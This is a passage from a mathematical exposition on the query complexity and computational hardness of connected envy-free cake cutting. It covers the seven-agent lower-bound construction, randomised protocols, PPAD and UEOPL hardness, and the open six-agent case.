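Each point also has its own time slot, during which the curve responsible for it either passes the point's place or makes a detour. A single probe reveals which happens and where any detour goes. Detours reach into neighbouring layers, which are each 3N grid steps wide, so a slot of 24N time steps is long enough for any detour. Only about N of the N² points need a detour, but every point gets a slot of this length because the timetable has to be known without probing. The whole journey therefore takes about 24N³ time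 steps.

### Seven valuations that encode the curves

The cake consists of seven stretches of equal length. Each agent puts extra value on the centres of two stretches, and these pairs link all seven agents in a cycle. When ε is small enough, every ε-envy-free division has one centre in each piece and gives each agent one of her two centres. If one agent gets the later of her two centres, the other agent who puts extra value on that centre must also get the later of hers, and so on around the cycle, so only two assignments are possible.

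The next step comes from *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026). Each piece gets a number q, calculated from the positions of the cuts, so that the difference between an agent's values for her two possible pieces equals the difference between their q's. If everyone takes the earlier of her two pieces, each q must be at least the next one in the cycle minus the allowed envy. The seven inequalities form a cycle, so all the q's are nearly equal. If everyone takes the later piece, the inequalities are reversed and the q's are again nearly equal.

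A longer piece has a larger q. Small adjustments to the valuations around the second and fifth cuts add further terms to the q's, and the cuts have to shift to keep the q's equal. Let s and t be the distances of the second and fifth cuts from their standard positions. Let S be the number between 0 and 1 that is closest to s, and T the number in this range that is closest to t. Then S serves as a time on the red curve R, and T as a time on the blue curve B. With suitable coefficients, the near-equality of the q's gives

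(s − S, t − T) ≈ δ · (B(T) − R(S)),

where δ is the strength of the adjustments and the error is at most a constant times ε.

If s and t are both between 0 and 1, the left side is zero, so the curves are within a constant times ε/δ of each other. If s is negative, then S is 0 and the first number on the left is negative. But the red curve starts at the left edge of the square, so the blue curve cannot be further left, and the first number on the right is not negative. These two numbers can agree only if both are close to zero, so the horizontal positions again nearly match. The other cases work similarly.

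For more than seven agents, the proof splits a stretch that is not next to either of these cuts into several.

### What a query reveals about the path

A Robertson–Webb query returns an exact real number, which could in principle encode the whole path. The valuations prevent this by depending on the curves only in two narrow bands around the second and fifth cuts.

The value of the cake to the left of a point depends on at most one position of one curve, so one probe is enough to determine it. An Eval query involves two points and therefore needs at most two probes. One additional probe at the start reveals the first time slot.

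For a Cut query, the part of the path that determines the answer is not known in advance. The proof first calculates the answer for curves that make no detours after the first slot, which requires no further probes. Detours only reach neighbouring layers and δ reduces their effect, so the true answer lies in a short range around the calculated one. Inside a band, this range covers fewer than N time steps, while a slot lasts 24N, so it touches at most two unknown slots. Probing their two points gives the exact answer.

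### Where the exponent comes from

The grid is W = 3N² steps wide, and the timetable has M time steps, which is of order N³. The exponent follows from two requirements:

- The curves' positions must agree to within about 1/W to identify where they meet. An ε-envy-free division brings them within a constant times ε/δ, so ε can be at most of order δ/W.
- The adjustments must not make any cake worth less than nothing. The curves can move at a speed of up to M/W, so δ can be at most of order W/M.

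Together these mean ε must be of order (W/M)/W = 1/M, or about 1/N³. For a given ε, the path can therefore have on the order of ε^(−1/3) layers. Finding its end takes N−1 probes, and each query provides only a constant number of them, so the protocol needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/3) queries.

The width of the grid cancels out, so the exponent depends only on the length of the timetable. Curves with the same properties but only N² steps would raise the lower bound to ε^(−1/2). The exponent for seven agents is currently known only to lie between 1/3 and 1.

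The constants are so large that, with the values Mackenzie and Suzuki choose for seven agents, even a path with three layers requires an ε below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A path with 1,000 layers requires an ε below about 10⁻²⁵. The theorem is therefore of little use for seven heirs who would tolerate envy of a hundredth of the cake's value. They can use Brânzei and Nisan's cells, which take about 5,600 queries.

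The lower bound implies that no moving-knife procedure of the kind Brânzei and Nisan can simulate with O(log(1/ε)) queries can guarantee seven or more agents a connected envy-free division. It covers these procedures because the agents in its proof have values per unit of width that stay between fixed positive limits, as the simulation requires.

### Randomised protocols

Random choices do not avoid the bound. Mackenzie and Suzuki draw the path's point in each layer after the first at random and ask how often a method with q probes can name the last one. It might hit a later point of the path by luck, or guess the end without having seen it. Together these give it a success probability of at most

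(q + 1)/(N − q).

For 1,000 layers and 249 probes, this is 250/751, or about 1/3. A protocol that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every input must therefore often make queries amounting to more than N/4 probes. Its expected number of queries is again at least of order ε^(−1/3) on some input. The Lean verification does not cover this extension.

### When agents hand in their valuations

A query bound does not by itself show that a division is hard to compute. If each agent hands in a program that calculates her value for any interval, an algorithm can read the program and may discover things that would take many queries to find out. To show that the problem is still hard, one has to prove that a fast algorithm for it would also solve other problems that seem to have none. Two classes of search problems serve this purpose:

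- PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding another end of a path in a huge directed graph, given one end and a short program that names each point's neighbours.
- UEOPL is the part of PPAD in which the path is meant to be unique and an easily computed number increases along it.

Mackenzie and Suzuki prove that connected ε-envy-free division is at least as hard as every problem in UEOPL for any fixed number of agents from seven up. For 13 or more agents, it is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PPAD. For up to five agents, a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a division. The proof for seven agents again uses the crossing-curves problem, which Hollender and colleagues had shown to be UEOPL-hard. UEOPL includes simple stochastic games, for which decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm, so a fast algorithm for seven agents would be a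 major surprise.

For a fixed number of agents, the hardness depends on how the valuations are described. The hard valuations have short programs, but their value per unit of width may change at exponentially many places. If each agent had to list these places, finding an exact connected division would take polynomial time. Kawase and colleagues show that when the number of agents can grow, the problem is PPAD-complete even with such lists. In their instances, each agent's value per unit of width takes only two levels, one twice the other, and changes at most six times.

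### Six agents

Six is the only number of agents for which nobody knows whether some power of log(1/ε) queries is enough. For monotone valuations, Hollender and Rubinstein reduce the problem with n agents to the problem with n+1, so six agents cannot be much easier than five.

The five-agent search does not extend directly to six agents. If it settled two of six pieces, four would remain, and the demands would be points in three-dimensional space, where a path around the boundary of a square no longer has a winding number. The lower-bound construction uses seven stretches of cake to encode the two coordinates of both curves, and no version with six is known. Mackenzie and Suzuki also tried their AI systems on the six-agent case, without success.
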